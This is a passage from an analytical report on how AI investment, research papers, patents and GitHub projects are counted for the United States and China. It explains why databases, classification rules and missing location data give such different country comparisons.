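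Double counting, by contrast, inflates the Chinese total. Of the 9,623 firms, 4,115 also had money from private funds, and these shared firms make up 52% of the state funds' AI portfolio. If a state fund and a private fund join the same round, a database may record the whole round as private investment. It may also wrongly classify an intermediate fund as a private investor, and about 80% of the state funds' AI transactions went through intermediate funds. In the extreme case, where Quid's private total already includes all the state money in the shared firms, only about $88 billion would be new, and the ratio for the full period would be 3.4 instead of 2.4. The broad keywords also inflate the Chinese total, since Quid would not count every robotics or automation firm as AI.

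The calculation includes no American public money either. Adding the $20.4 billion of federal contracts and grants that Stanford HAI found for 2013 to 2024 raises the ratio only from 2.4 to 2.5. But awarding contracts is different from buying shares, and the Chinese government also buys AI, spending $5.6 billion a year according to Beraja and colleagues. The US government has also begun buying stakes in companies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* mentions 30 announced federal investments worth $26.7 billion across all industries.

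Some totals for American "private" investment include money from foreign governments. PitchBook and NVCA count investments by sovereign wealth funds, which are state-owned, and note that a government took part in the $2 billion first funding round of Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company. It is hard to defend a comparison that includes such money for the United States but excludes government guidance funds for China.

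Counting state money would also lower the 2025 ratio of 23, though the size of the drop is a guess. The $184 billion spread over a decade is about $18 billion a year. If the guidance funds had invested that much in 2025, the ratio would be about 9. They may have invested less, because the number of new funds set up each year has halved since 2019. China also announced a $138 billion state venture fund for AI and other technologies in March 2025, but the announcement alone doesn't show how much of the money will go to AI or when.

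### Why the databases disagree

Even for private investment alone, data firms give different totals. TechBriefly's *Mega deals dominate AI landscape with $163 billion in 2025* (2026) reports a world total of $211 billion from Crunchbase. Crowdfund Insider's *AI Sector Remains Steady with Consistent VC Inflows, Shifting Deal Dynamics* (2026) gives $225.8 billion from CB Insights. PitchBook's figures, as GamesBeat reports them, imply about $270 billion.

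| Database | World, 2025 | American companies, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Quid (Stanford HAI) | $344.7 billion | $285.9 billion |
| PitchBook (GamesBeat) | About $270 billion | $222.1 billion |
| Preqin (OECD) | $258.7 billion | $194 billion |
| CB Insights (Crowdfund Insider) | $225.8 billion | – |
| Crunchbase (TechBriefly) | $211 billion | $166 billion |

The gap between the highest and lowest world totals is $134 billion, more than ten times Quid's figure for China. Part of the gap arises because the databases define investment differently. Preqin's figures cover only venture capital, including corporate venture capital, while Quid's also include private equity. State-level figures suggest how much this matters. Stanford HAI reports $218 billion of AI investment in California in 2025, but NVCA reports only $191.2 billion of venture capital there across all industries. For Colorado, the figures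 are $19 billion and $7.6 billion. Quid must be counting deals that NVCA does not, probably including private equity investments in data-centre companies.

Investment totals also depend on whether they include debt. PitchBook includes rounds that combine equity and debt. In January 2026 xAI announced a $20 billion round, of which $7.5 billion was equity, according to CB Insights' *AI of the tiger* (2026). A total that counts only equity would include $7.5 billion from that deal instead of the full $20 billion.

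Databases also disagree about the largest companies' funding. CB Insights reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI raised a total of $86.3 billion in 2025. The web summary of the NVCA yearbook says that these three plus CoreWeave and Databricks raised "nearly $60 billion". The second total is lower despite including two more companies, so the two sources can't be counting the same deals in the same way. One may count money when investors promise it and the other when they pay it, but neither source explains the difference. Deal dates can vary too. KPMG's *Venture Pulse Q4 2025* puts OpenAI's $40 billion round in the third quarter of 2025, while other sources put it in the first.

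The totals also depend on which companies are labelled as AI, most of all for generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. For 2025, Stanford HAI counts $170.9 billion of investment in generative AI companies, while the OECD counts $35.3 billion. The OECD's figure is smaller than OpenAI's round alone, so the OECD must leave OpenAI, or part of its funding, out of the generative category. For AI in general, the OECD puts the share of the world's venture capital at 61%, while the consultancy Bain's *Global Venture Capital Outlook* (2026) puts it at "more than a quarter".

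Even one firm's figures change. In July 2025 Struta (2025), writing for S&P Global, put generative AI funding in 2024 at $58.7 billion, but in October gave $37.2 billion for the same year. The following January, PitchBook and NVCA reported $339.4 billion of American venture capital for 2025, and three months later NVCA's yearbook lowered this to $320 billion. The yearbook's web summary gives the new total but keeps AI's old share of 65.4% and value of $222 billion, although 65.4% of $320 billion is only $209 billion. PitchBook's *Access AI/ML Investment Landscape* gives a world total of $243.9 billion, some $26 billion below the table's, perhaps because PitchBook's analysts keep a separate AI series. PitchBook's *Q2 2025 AI VC Trends* divides that series into segments such as horizontal platforms and autonomous machines.

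The databases' 2025 figures are closer for China than for the United States. The OECD reports $13.9 billion for Chinese firms, close to Quid's $12.4 billion. Its American figure is lower than Quid's, so the ratio of American to Chinese investment is 14 in the OECD data and 23 in Quid's. PitchBook counts only about $13 billion of AI venture capital in all of Asia.

Over longer periods, the sources disagree most about China's total. MUFG reproduces OECD totals for 2012 to 2024 of $598 billion for the United States and $276 billion for China, a ratio of 2.2 before adding the guidance funds. Stanford HAI's totals to the end of 2024 are about $471 billion and $119 billion, a ratio of 3.9. Self-driving cars may explain some of the difference. In the OECD's data, AI firms in mobility and autonomous vehicles received $147.4 billion between 2012 and 2022, 94% of it in the United States and China,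 and a keyword search may miss some car and taxi companies that the OECD's classification includes. Preqin may also record more rounds that had state-backed investors. If so, adding the guidance funds' $184 billion to the OECD's Chinese figure would count much of the state money twice.

### Giant rounds and circular money

A few deals dominate each of these totals. In the OECD's data, the average AI deal in 2025 was worth $35.8 million, but the median was only $5 million. Stanford HAI counts 5,505 private investment events, of which 28 exceeded $1 billion. OpenAI's $40 billion round was 14% of the American total and more than three times the Chinese total.

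PitchBook and NVCA say that half of all American venture money in 2025 went into 0.05% of deals. That would be about eight deals, which is hard to reconcile with the yearbook's statement that ten companies received 30% of the money. A misplaced decimal point seems likely.

The United States would still lead without these few companies, but by less. Taking OpenAI's round out of Stanford HAI's figures lowers the ratio of American to Chinese investment from 23 to about 20. Removing everything that CB Insights records for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI lowers it to about 16, though this estimate is rough because it mixes two databases. Investment has become more concentrated since then. OpenAI and Anthropic raised $217 billion in the first half of 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Global venture funding hits record $510B in first half* (2026), more than Crunchbase counted for all AI companies worldwide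 in 2025. The US total for private AI investment now depends heavily on when these two companies raise money and whether they do so privately. Once either lists its shares, the money it raises will no longer count as private investment.

Some of the money in these rounds also goes back to the investor. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in an AI laboratory, which then spends $8 billion renting the cloud company's computers. The investment total rises by $10 billion and the cloud company reports $8 billion of revenue, but the laboratory has only $2 billion for anything else. Chip suppliers can make the same kind of deal. Nvidia invested in Thinking Machines Lab's first round, and a company that trains AI models is a likely customer for its chips.

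NVCA cites industry estimates that up to 30% of AI deal value involves circular arrangements between cloud companies and model developers. Subtracting 30% from Stanford HAI's American total would leave about $200 billion, or 16 times the Chinese figure. That is close to the largest reduction the estimate allows, because some of the money in these arrangements still pays for staff and other costs.

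Whether to subtract the $8 billion depends on the question. The laboratory in the example does get $8 billion of computing, so the full amount belongs in a measure of the resources its researchers can use. The $10 billion is much weaker evidence of what independent investors think the laboratory is worth, because the cloud company was partly buying a customer.

### Capital expenditure and spending inside companies

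Large technology companies pay for much of their AI from revenue, without a funding round. The Congressional Research Service estimates that major American companies, such as Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, spent about $420 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025. This is more than Quid's worldwide total for private investment, and more than twice what Chinese guidance funds put into AI firms between 2000 and mid-2023.

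Comparable Chinese totals are harder to find. Stanford HAI's chart of capital expenditure covers five companies, all American. Individual companies' plans give a rough idea of the gap in 2026. Amazon told investors in February 2026 that it expected about $200 billion of capital expenditure that year. Alibaba announced in February 2025 that it would spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, or roughly $18 billion a year. Amazon's figure is about eleven times Alibaba's yearly average, but it includes warehouses and delivery equipment, while Alibaba's plan covers only computing. The comparison also leaves out other companies that build data centres, including ByteDance, Tencent and China's state telecoms operators.

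Adding capital expenditure to private investment would count some money twice. A laboratory raises money from investors and spends some of it renting computers, and the cloud company uses the rent to help pay for its next data centre. The same dollars appear first as private investment and later as capital expenditure.

The OECD and the European Commission have tried to measure all AI spending, including what companies and governments spend internally. Their method, described in the OECD's *Measuring AI investment*, starts from official statistics on broad categories of spending and multiplies each by an estimate of AI's share. For computer hardware, that share is the percentage of a country's computing and communications patents that concern AI. If a country spends €10 billion on hardware and 8% of those patents concern AI, the method counts €800 million as AI investment, regardless of how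 the hardware is used.

According to the OECD's *What gets measured gets managed*, the European Union invested €257 billion in AI in 2023, of which 73% was private. Stanford HAI counted only $20.9 billion of private investment in European AI companies in 2025. Most of the difference comes from the OECD's broader definition. Spending on skills, such as the pay of computing specialists and university teachers, makes up 41% of the OECD total.

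The European Union had set itself a target of €20 billion a year by 2030, and the new measure put its investment in 2023 at €257 billion, almost thirteen times that amount. Joint Research Centre (2022), an earlier study by the Commission's own researchers, estimated investment of €12.7 billion to €16 billion in 2020 and growth of 43% to 51% in 2019. Even growing at 51% a year, €16 billion would have reached only about €55 billion by 2023, so most of the increase to €257 billion must come from the change of method.

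The method can compare only a few countries, and China isn't one of them. It puts American investment in AI research and development at about €90 billion, roughly nine times Britain's. In Stanford HAI's data for 2025, American private investment in AI is 48 times Britain's. American companies' lead over British ones seems to be much larger in raising private money than in research spending.

### Which country gets the credit

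The OECD sorts deals by the investor's country as well as by the company's headquarters, and sorting by investor halves the American lead over China. American firms received 14 times as much AI venture capital as Chinese firms in 2025, but American investors supplied only about 7 times as much as Chinese investors ($124 billion against $17.2 billion). Missing data explain some of the drop, since about $36 billion came from investors whose country the OECD couldn't identify. British investors supplied $20.7 billion, more than Chinese investors did, although British and Chinese firms received almost the same amount.

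The OECD splits each deal equally among the investors' countries, so one huge round can distort these figures. A $40 billion round with investors from four countries would add $10 billion to each country's total. A few deals like that could account for much of Britain's total.

National accounts instead record investment where the spending takes place. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) examines how these accounts capture AI and gives data centres a crucial role. If Microsoft builds a data centre in India, India's accounts record the investment even though the owner is American. The chips inside it also count as imports, which are subtracted when calculating GDP. In December 2025, Microsoft pledged $17.5 billion for AI infrastructure in India. Stanford HAI puts that year's private investment in Indian AI companies at $4.1 billion. A pledge isn't a year's spending, but India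 could look like a major location for AI rather than a minor one if investment is counted by where it is spent instead of where companies are headquartered.

Companies that move are even harder to assign to a country. Manus, which makes AI agents, began in China. In April 2025 it raised $75 million in a round led by the American venture firm Benchmark, and later that year it moved its headquarters to Singapore. A database that keeps the address at the time of the deal assigns the $75 million to China, while one that uses the current address assigns it to Singapore. Most or all of the money is American if it is counted by the investor's country. If it is counted by where it is spent, the answer changes within the year because the company's payroll moved from China to Singapore.

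The sum is tiny next to the American total, but it would be about 4% of Singapore's $1.8 billion for 2025. If a database updates old deals with new addresses, a company's move out of China also lowers China's recorded investment for the years before it left. Offshore registration causes a similar problem. A Chinese start-up may raise money through a parent company in the Cayman Islands, so people compiling a database have to check where the business operates as well as its legal address.

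### What a dollar buys

Totals in dollars usually convert yuan at market exchange rates, without adjusting for local prices. The effect of adjusting depends on what a laboratory buys. Suppose a Chinese laboratory spends 60% of its budget on chips and other equipment at world prices, and 40% on staff who cost half as much as American staff. Each dollar then buys as much as $1.40 would in the United States.

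That adjustment would lower the 2025 ratio of 23 to about 16, so cheaper staff would explain only part of the gap in private investment. But it would turn the ratio of 1.2 for the period to 2023, which includes state funds, into a small Chinese lead. The shares in this example are invented, and the real adjustment could be smaller, because a laboratory that can't legally buy the best chips may pay more for less computing, and the most sought-after AI researchers can command high pay in any country.

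Much of the money also goes to companies that don't build leading models. By CB Insights' count, developers of large language models, the models behind chatbots, received 41% of AI funding in 2025. In Stanford HAI's data, the category that includes models and infrastructure drew $143.2 billion, or 42% of private investment. The rest went to fields such as drug discovery and legal software.

Equal sums of state and private investment also don't produce equal results. Beraja and colleagues compared Chinese AI firms by the number of software products they had registered. Firms with private backers had produced about three times as much software at the time of investment as firms with state backers. The state-backed firms then grew faster, by around 500% by the end of 2023, but from a lower base, and the privately backed firms still had the larger total output. State funds may be good at finding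 promising firms that private investors overlook, or private investors may have reached the strongest firms first. Either way, state guidance funds and private funds invested in firms at different stages, and adding their investments together hides that. Counts of registered software are a crude measure of output, since a minor program counts as much as a major one.

Investment is better evidence of the resources a country's companies can draw on than of what they can build. It is counted when a company raises the money, which the company may take years to spend. OpenAI's $40 billion counts in full in 2025, regardless of how much the company spent that year.

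## Counting papers, patents and code

Papers, patents and public code are closer to results than investment is, because they record work that someone has already done. They also give a less one-sided picture. Every figure in the table comes from Stanford HAI's 2026 edition, and the last column divides the American figure by the Chinese one.

| What is counted | Period | United States | China | Ratio |
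|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI papers | 2024 | 7.3% | 17.8% | 0.4 |
| Citations of AI papers | 2024 | 12.6% | 20.6% | 0.6 |
| Papers among the 100 most cited | 2024 | 46 | 41 | 1.1 |
| AI patents granted | 2024 | 12.1% | 74.2% | 0.2 |
| Citations of AI patents in later patents | 2010–2024 | 51.9% | 29.8% | 1.7 |
| AI projects on GitHub with at least ten stars | 2025 | 31.7% | 11.0% | 2.9 |
| Stars given to those projects | Up to 2025 | 30 million | 9 million | 3.3 |

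The United States does better in papers, patents and code when they are measured by how much attention other people pay to them than when they are measured by volume. Part of this pattern is real, and part comes from missing records, mismatched dates and rules for what counts as AI. These factors affect each row differently.

### Which papers are about AI

Suppose engineers at the invented imaging firm publish a paper in a radiology journal on finding lung tumours with convolutional networks. A keyword search finds it if the title or abstract contains a term on the list. A venue rule, which counts only papers from AI conferences and journals, misses it. A rule based on subject tags counts it if the database has tagged it "artificial intelligence", but not if the only tag is "radiology". A trained classifier compares the wording of the abstract with that of papers people have already labelled.

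CSET gets its labelled examples from arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, often before formal publication. Authors and editors there assign each paper to subject categories. The classifier learns which wording goes with the AI categories, then estimates whether a paper from another source would fall into one of them.

Stanford HAI uses the CSO Classifier to identify AI papers in OpenAlex, a free database of academic publications. The classifier uses a map of 15,000 computer science topics and 166,000 links between them. It first searches each paper's title and abstract for exact topic names. Next it uses word embeddings, which represent the meanings of words as numbers, to find related topics that the text doesn't name. Finally it drops topics that don't fit with the others and adds the wider fields that the remaining topics belong to. The count covers only AI papers within computer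 science, and Stanford HAI found about 258,000 of these in 2024. The tumour paper could therefore be left out because its subject is medical, even if it uses a lot of AI.

Some methods combine keywords with a classifier. Stanford HAI's *2021 AI Index Report* (2021) describes one that the publisher Elsevier built for its database, Scopus. Elsevier graded about 800 search terms as core, medium or low, and gave them weights of 5, 3 and 1. A paper with two core terms and one medium term scores 13. Elsevier divided this score by the length of the title and abstract, then fed the result into a classifier with other information, such as the paper's subject codes. The weights reflect that "neural network" is better evidence of AI than a term that statisticians also use, though their values look arbitrary.

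Methods that find similar numbers of AI papers may not find the same papers. Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham (2023) compared four methods in CSET's *Identifying AI Research*, and Beckert and Kroll (2024) summarise the results in *Definition of the research and innovation field of "Artificial Intelligence"*, a review for the German research institute Fraunhofer ISI. The arXiv classifier and a method based on subject tags each found 2.7 million AI papers, a list of 104 keywords found 2.5 million, and a method based on clusters of related research found 1.7 million. Although the classifier and the keyword list produced similar totals, the classifier found 81% of the papers from AI conferences and the keyword list found only 50%.

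CSET recommends the classifier for English-language papers. Beckert and Kroll prefer the keyword list for mapping the field, arguing that arXiv and the conferences represent only part of AI research. Each choice is reasonable for a different purpose. Missing half of the conference papers is a serious fault in a study of who is advancing machine learning, because researchers in that field publish much of their best work at conferences. It matters less in a study of how widely scientists use AI.

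The classifier also makes many mistakes. Toney-Wails, Schoeberl and Dunham (2024), in *AI on AI*, trained a replacement on labels produced by GPT, OpenAI's language model. The replacement was 82% accurate in their test, nine percentage points better than the version trained on arXiv categories.

Keyword lists also go out of date. Beckert and Kroll point out that CSET's 104 terms include "random forest" and "handwriting recognition" but not "large language model", "transformer" or "chatbot". Their own list adds the newer terms, but it also includes "big data analytics" and "decision support system", which would bring in many papers that have little to do with AI. Expert reviewers of a 2020 OECD list considered 39 of its 168 keywords somewhat general, including "robot" and "text mining".

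Philip Shapira and his colleagues Liu and Yue tried to choose keywords more systematically in a 2021 study that Beckert and Kroll review. They extracted 204 frequent terms from more than 40,000 papers in AI journals and subject categories, then measured how often each occurred together with ten core terms, such as "machine learning" and "expert system". They automatically accepted the 28 terms that scored at least 70%, checked those between 30% and 70% by hand, and accepted 62 of them. This careful procedure still excluded "computer vision" and "chatbots", which fell short of the threshold. Hung (2025), in *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025*, reports that the three researchers also compared their search with three earlier ones. The searches produced collections of papers that differed substantially in size and content.

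### A rule that missed most of an AI conference

The choice of subject tags can matter as much as the choice of keywords. Stanford HAI's 2021 AI Index counted papers tagged "artificial intelligence" in Microsoft Academic Graph, a database that has since closed. The OECD used the same database but also accepted "machine learning" and its subtopics. A biology paper that used machine learning would usually count under the OECD's rule but not under Stanford HAI's.

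Microsoft's narrower rule also left out work that was clearly AI. Only 25% of the 2020 papers from AAAI, one of the oldest general AI conferences, were in the original conference data. A count based on this rule is therefore a poor measure of the size of the field.

Stanford HAI published charts under both rules and found the overall trends "very similar". This supports using either rule for broad trends, since a rule that misses a steady proportion of papers can still show growth correctly. The support is weaker for comparing countries whose shares are only a percentage point or two apart, because a country that specialises in machine learning would have a larger share under the OECD's rule.

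### Different databases, different leaders

The databases behind these counts cover Chinese research unevenly. As of 2022, CSET's collection included China National Knowledge Infrastructure, a large database of Chinese publications. CSET's *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research* (Aiken, Dunham and colleagues, 2024) describes a later version of the collection with six sources, which do not include that database. Losing it must reduce coverage of Chinese-language work most. Stanford HAI's count has a similar gap because it includes only publications in English.

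Beckert and Kroll collected country comparisons from several studies, and the leader changes with the database, the type of publication and the period.

| What is counted | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in dblp, a computer science database | 2013–2022 | United States first with 38.7%, Germany third |
| Papers in OpenAlex, OECD rule | 2023 | China first, United States second among single countries |
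| Citations of conference papers | 2021 | United States 23.9%, China 22.0% |
| Papers in repositories such as arXiv | 2021 | United States 23.5%, China 11.9% |
| Citations of papers in repositories | 2021 | United States 29.2%, China 21.0% |

China was well ahead in journal articles over the same period. Depending on the measure, either country could therefore credibly be described as the leader in AI research in the early 2020s.

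Germany probably ranks third in dblp because a German university and a German research centre run the database. When Beckert and Kroll checked OpenAlex, Germany came fifth. Adding up ten years of papers also favours countries that were ahead at the start of the decade.

Later editions of the same tracker can also revise the figures drastically. Stanford HAI's 2022 and 2023 editions both had data up to 2021. The 2022 edition gave the United States 29.5% of conference citations and China 15.3%, while the 2023 edition gave 23.9% and 22.0%. The American lead shrank from 14 percentage points to less than two, and Beckert and Kroll note that the later edition didn't explain why.

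The year China overtook the United States is just as uncertain. Hung puts it between 2005 and 2006, using the OpenAlex database, while Shapira and colleagues (2021) put it in 2011, using Web of Science. For journal articles alone, Stanford HAI found that China led briefly in 2004 and again from 2017. In Hung's data, China's share fell from 28.7% in 2010 to 17.0% in 2015 before rising to 35.9% in 2025. Changes in what the database covered probably explain part of such a steep fall, so a precise date for the crossover is not very reliable.

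### Papers without a country

The largest problem with the 2024 country shares is that many papers have no assigned country. Stanford HAI gives China 17.8%, Europe 11.1%, India 7.6% and the United States 7.3%. A further 39.3% is "unknown", more than twice China's share. OpenAlex assigns countries through authors' institutions, but a record may omit the institution, name it in a form the software can't match, or belong to an author with too few earlier papers for the software to infer it.

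(Strictly speaking, these seem to be shares of country credits rather than of papers. Stanford HAI uses whole counting, so shares of papers would add up to more than 100%. The published shares add up to exactly 100%.)

Leaving out papers whose country is unknown raises every country's share in the same proportion. The remaining papers make up 60.7% of the total, so China's share rises from 17.8% to about 29% (17.8 ÷ 0.607), and the American share rises to about 12%. India's share is slightly larger than the American share whether or not the unknown papers are counted.

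| Share of AI papers, 2024 | Including unknown | Known countries only |
|---|---|---|
| China | 17.8% | 29.2% |
| Europe | 11.1% | 18.2% |
| India | 7.6% | 12.4% |
| United States | 7.3% | 12.0% |
| Rest of the world | 17.1% | 28.1% |
| Unknown | 39.3% | – |

The right-hand column is a better estimate only if the unknown papers come from the same mix of countries as the known ones. The unknown papers could in principle change the order, but to draw level with China, the United States would need a share of them about 27 percentage points higher than China's, for instance 40% against 13%. Among the known papers, China's share is 17 points higher than the American share. It is hard to believe that the unknown papers differ that much from the known ones.

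Papers with no known institution could still narrow the gap. Repository papers may be more likely to fall into this group, since authors upload them in no standard format, and American researchers have posted more of them than Chinese researchers. Repository papers made up about 24% of the 2024 total. If all of them were among the unknown papers, with the same American and Chinese shares as in 2021, and the other unknown papers matched the known ones, the United States would have about 15% of all AI papers and China about 25%. China would still lead by about 1.7 to 1, down from 2.4 to 1, under these assumptions, which deliberately favor the United States.

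Missing data are a bigger problem for trends. The American share fell by three percentage points between 2023 and 2024, but the share of papers with no known country jumped in the same year, probably because of changes in the database. When that unknown share grows, every country's share falls even if its output doesn't. Stanford HAI's chart of world regions gives an unknown share of 37.3% for 2024, so the report is inconsistent about how much data is missing.

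Missing location data affects other editions and trackers too. In Microsoft's database, 30% of journal and conference records from the previous 20 to 30 years had no country, according to Stanford HAI. Hung uses the OECD's version of OpenAlex, in which only about 51% of AI papers have a known institution. Hung calculates shares without the rest, which gives China 33.1% in 2024. The same database can therefore produce a Chinese share of 18%, 29% or 33% for a single year.

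The gap between 29% and 33% comes from smaller choices, including the rule for splitting credit. For a paper with two American authors, one Chinese author and one British author, Stanford HAI now gives each country a full credit. In its 2021 edition, the figures from Microsoft's database gave each country a third. The OECD's method, which Hung follows, divides credit by author, so the United States gets half and China and Britain get a quarter each. Giving every country full credit tends to favour countries whose researchers often work with foreigners. Hung's figures also use the broader tag rule and exclude Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan.

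### The most-cited papers

Counting papers gives a weak paper as much weight as an important one, and the usual remedy is to count citations. The United States does better relative to China as the measure becomes more selective. In 2024 it had 0.4 times as many AI papers as China, 0.6 times as many citations and 1.1 times as many papers among the 100 most cited. These ratios are safer to compare than the shares, because a change in the number of papers whose country is unknown leaves them the same if it affects both countries in the same proportion.

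Which country leads in highly cited AI papers depends on how "highly cited" is defined. Hung uses the OECD's definition, roughly the top quarter of AI papers by citations per year, and finds that China recently had the largest share. In Stanford HAI's far smaller list of 100 papers, the United States still leads China by 46 to 41, down from 64 to 33 in 2021.

A lead of five papers could easily be reversed. Stanford HAI lists Hong Kong separately, with 15 papers in the top 100. If at least six of these had no co-author in mainland China, combining the two totals would put China ahead. The ten places in Stanford HAI's chart have 155 credits for the 100 papers, so many papers have authors in more than one place. The 2024 list could also change as recent papers gather citations.

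Zeta Alpha, a Dutch software company, ranked the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2022 using arXiv and the search engine Semantic Scholar. Beckert and Kroll report that it credited 68 to the United States and 27 to China. Stanford HAI's list of the same length for that year credits them with 58 and 34. Zeta Alpha counted citations only until early 2023, which favours papers that attracted immediate attention. Papers on language models did so after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and American companies wrote many of them.

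Citations also depend on where researchers publish. Stanford HAI found that the 20 leading AI conferences accounted for 13.7% of all AI conference papers in Microsoft's database but 47% of the citations. A country could therefore double its output at minor conferences without adding much to its influence. But a paper can also be cited because it comes from a famous institution, belongs to a large field or provides a convenient dataset, so a high count is better evidence of attention than of quality.

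Paper counts may also be missing more of the most advanced work. Companies wrote 19 of the top 100 papers in 2022 and only six in 2024, though they now produce over 90% of notable models. Hung suggests that part of the fall in America's share of papers comes from researchers moving to companies whose work is less likely to appear in OpenAlex. If so, a country's paper count can fall because its AI industry is strong enough to hire these researchers and has a commercial reason to keep their results private. Paper counts would then remain a good measure of open research but become steadily less useful for judging what a country's laboratories know how to do.

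### Four ways to find an AI patent

In theory, patents capture some of the commercial work that papers miss, but deciding which patents concern AI is even harder than classifying papers. In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence as a General Purpose Technology with Patent Data*, Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues (2022) used four methods to identify AI patents among those the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) granted between 1990 and 2019.

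| Method | How it identifies an AI patent | Patents found |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords | AI terms in the text | 67,187 |
| WIPO (the UN's patent agency) | Technology codes, keywords and fields of application | 158,652 |
| Scientific citations | Links to AI research papers | 178,004 |
| USPTO | Machine learning | 595,047 |

The largest count is almost nine times the smallest. AI accounts for 3% to 17% of the patents in the study, depending on the method. A patent on the imaging firm's tumour software might count as AI under all four methods, while one on a self-focusing camera might count only under the USPTO's.

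Together the four methods identified 735,565 patents as AI, but only 1.36% of these, or about 10,000, were identified by all four. That figure slightly exaggerates the disagreement, because the keyword method found so few patents that the four-way overlap could not have exceeded 9%. Still, all three other methods identified only about 15% of the keyword patents, and no two methods overlapped by much more than 20%. The published totals imply that just one method identified at least 64% of the patents as AI.

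The disagreement about growth is worse for policy. In the last years of the study, patents found through scientific citations and the USPTO's method were growing more slowly, while those found by keywords and WIPO's method were growing faster. A minister who asked in 2019 whether AI invention was levelling off could have received either answer, depending on the method.

Hötte and colleagues test whether each set of patents behaves like a general-purpose technology, meaning one that grows quickly, spreads to many industries and complements other inventions, as electricity did. They don't say which method is most accurate. The simple keyword method gave the clearest results overall, but that doesn't prove it finds AI patents best, because a list of terms associated with deep learning will pick out a fast-growing group and may miss older or less fashionable kinds of AI. They advise using several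 methods and checking whether a conclusion holds across them.

The study covers a single patent office, so it can't show how much the method would change China's share of the world total. The method could easily matter for small countries. Stanford HAI finds that Denmark's AI patents cluster in wind power and energy, whereas American and Chinese ones cluster in computing and data processing. A rule that accepted only computing codes would exclude many of Denmark's AI patents and keep most of America's.

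### China's patents and America's citations

Patent offices granted about 131,000 AI patents in 2024, up from fewer than 4,000 in 2010. China had 74.2% of them and the United States 12.1%. Yet American patents receive 51.9% of forward citations, which are references to a patent in later patents, and Chinese ones receive 29.8%. This difference in citations doesn't by itself show that American patents are of higher quality.

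The two sets of figures cover different periods, though. The grants are for 2024 alone, while the citations are for patents granted from 2010 to 2024. The American share of grants was as high as 42.8% in 2015, when China's was much lower than it is now. Most AI patents take two to three years to receive their first citation, so there was barely time for anyone to cite the roughly 98,000 Chinese patents granted in 2024. Part of America's lead in citations therefore reflects its earlier lead in grants.

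Comparing patents of the same age is fairer. Stanford HAI estimates that ten years after publication, 19% of American AI patents have no citations, compared with 44% of Chinese ones, 42% of South Korean ones and 35% of European ones. Age therefore doesn't fully explain the American advantage. South Korean and European patents also go uncited much more often than American ones, which suggests that the gap isn't only due to a weakness of Chinese patents.

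Home bias is likely part of the explanation. Inventors and examiners mostly cite patents from their own country, which they can find and read more easily, so inventors receive more citations when their country's patents list more references. Suppose two countries have 1,000 equally good patents each, with ten references per patent in the first country and two in the second, and 80% of references in both countries are to domestic patents. The first country's patents receive 8,000 citations from home and 400 from abroad, while the second's receive 1,600 from home and 2,000 from abroad. The first country therefore receives 70% of all citations, even though its inventions are no better.

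The United States resembles the first country in this example, because American law requires applicants to disclose earlier work that they know to be relevant. Stanford HAI finds that American patents often cite Chinese ones, while Chinese patents cite American ones far less. Longer American reference lists explain this difference better than greater Chinese influence does, and they also explain some of America's 51.9%.

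Incentives to file patents also inflate China's 74.2%. A company normally pays for a patent to keep competitors from copying a product, but local governments in China long subsidized patents, which made it worthwhile to patent inventions with little commercial value. In 2021 the national patent office told them to phase out the payments by 2025. Beckert and Kroll cite an earlier finding that universities and research institutes, rather than companies, file most of China's AI patents. Those patents may describe sound research, but fewer of them will protect something on sale. No one knows how many of the 98,000 exist because of such incentives.

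Companies in every country file for the same invention in several markets, which inflates any count that doesn't group patents into families. Filing abroad costs money, so inventions patented in several countries are more likely to matter to their owners, and counting only those inventions would partly adjust for value. CSET's data would allow such a count because it records where an invention was first filed and where later filings followed. The count would be biased against companies that sell only in China, for example, since they have little reason to file elsewhere.

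Adjusting for population changes the ranking again. South Korea had 14.3 AI patents per 100,000 people in 2024, Luxembourg 12.3, China 7.0 and the United States 4.7. Luxembourg's figure represents only about 80 patents, which could all belong to a few companies that hold their patents there.

### Public code and the ten-star rule

Much of the practical work on AI appears as code on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share software, rather than in papers or patents. Stanford HAI counts 5.6 million AI projects there in 2025, up from 1,549 in 2011. Most are personal experiments that hardly anyone else has looked at, but each adds as much to the total as a tool that thousands of companies use.

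Stanford HAI therefore also counts projects with at least ten stars, which users give to projects they like or want to find again. Ten stars is a low threshold, but only 206,880 projects, or 3.7% of the total, meet it.

Stanford HAI publishes country shares only for the projects that meet the threshold. India has 5.2% of them, compared with 31.7% for the United States, 24.5% for Europe and 11.0% for China. India's share of all 5.6 million projects would depend almost entirely on those below the threshold. If Indian developers owned 15% of these smaller projects, for example, India's overall share would be 14.6%, nearly three times the published figure.

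India's share would probably be higher if projects needed no stars to be counted, because it is lower when stars are counted instead of projects. India has 5.2% of the projects with at least ten stars but only about 3.6% of the stars, or 2.5 million. American projects that pass the threshold average about 460 stars each, Chinese ones about 395 and Indian ones about 235.

Whether to apply the threshold depends on how the figure will be used. A study of how many people are learning to build AI should include small projects so that it captures beginners' first attempts. Researchers who want to know which countries produce tools that others rely on should leave those projects out, and probably set the threshold well above ten stars. Stars are an imperfect measure in either case, because older projects have had longer to collect them and projects with English instructions can attract users from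 more countries.

Chinese projects are also hard to locate. Earlier editions of the AI Index located every project by its owner's internet address. Many developers in China connect through a virtual private network (VPN), which sends their traffic through a server elsewhere, so a programmer in Shenzhen could appear to be in Tokyo or Los Angeles. For mainland China and Hong Kong, Stanford HAI now uses the location developers state in their GitHub profiles. It still uses internet addresses for everywhere else.

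The new rule is probably more accurate for China, but it treats countries differently. A developer in Shenzhen who leaves the profile blank may still be missing from China's total, while one who has moved to California without updating it may still count as Chinese. Developers elsewhere who use VPNs are still counted in the wrong place. Because the rule changed, China's 11.0% can be compared with its earlier shares only if those come from the recalculated series in the new edition.

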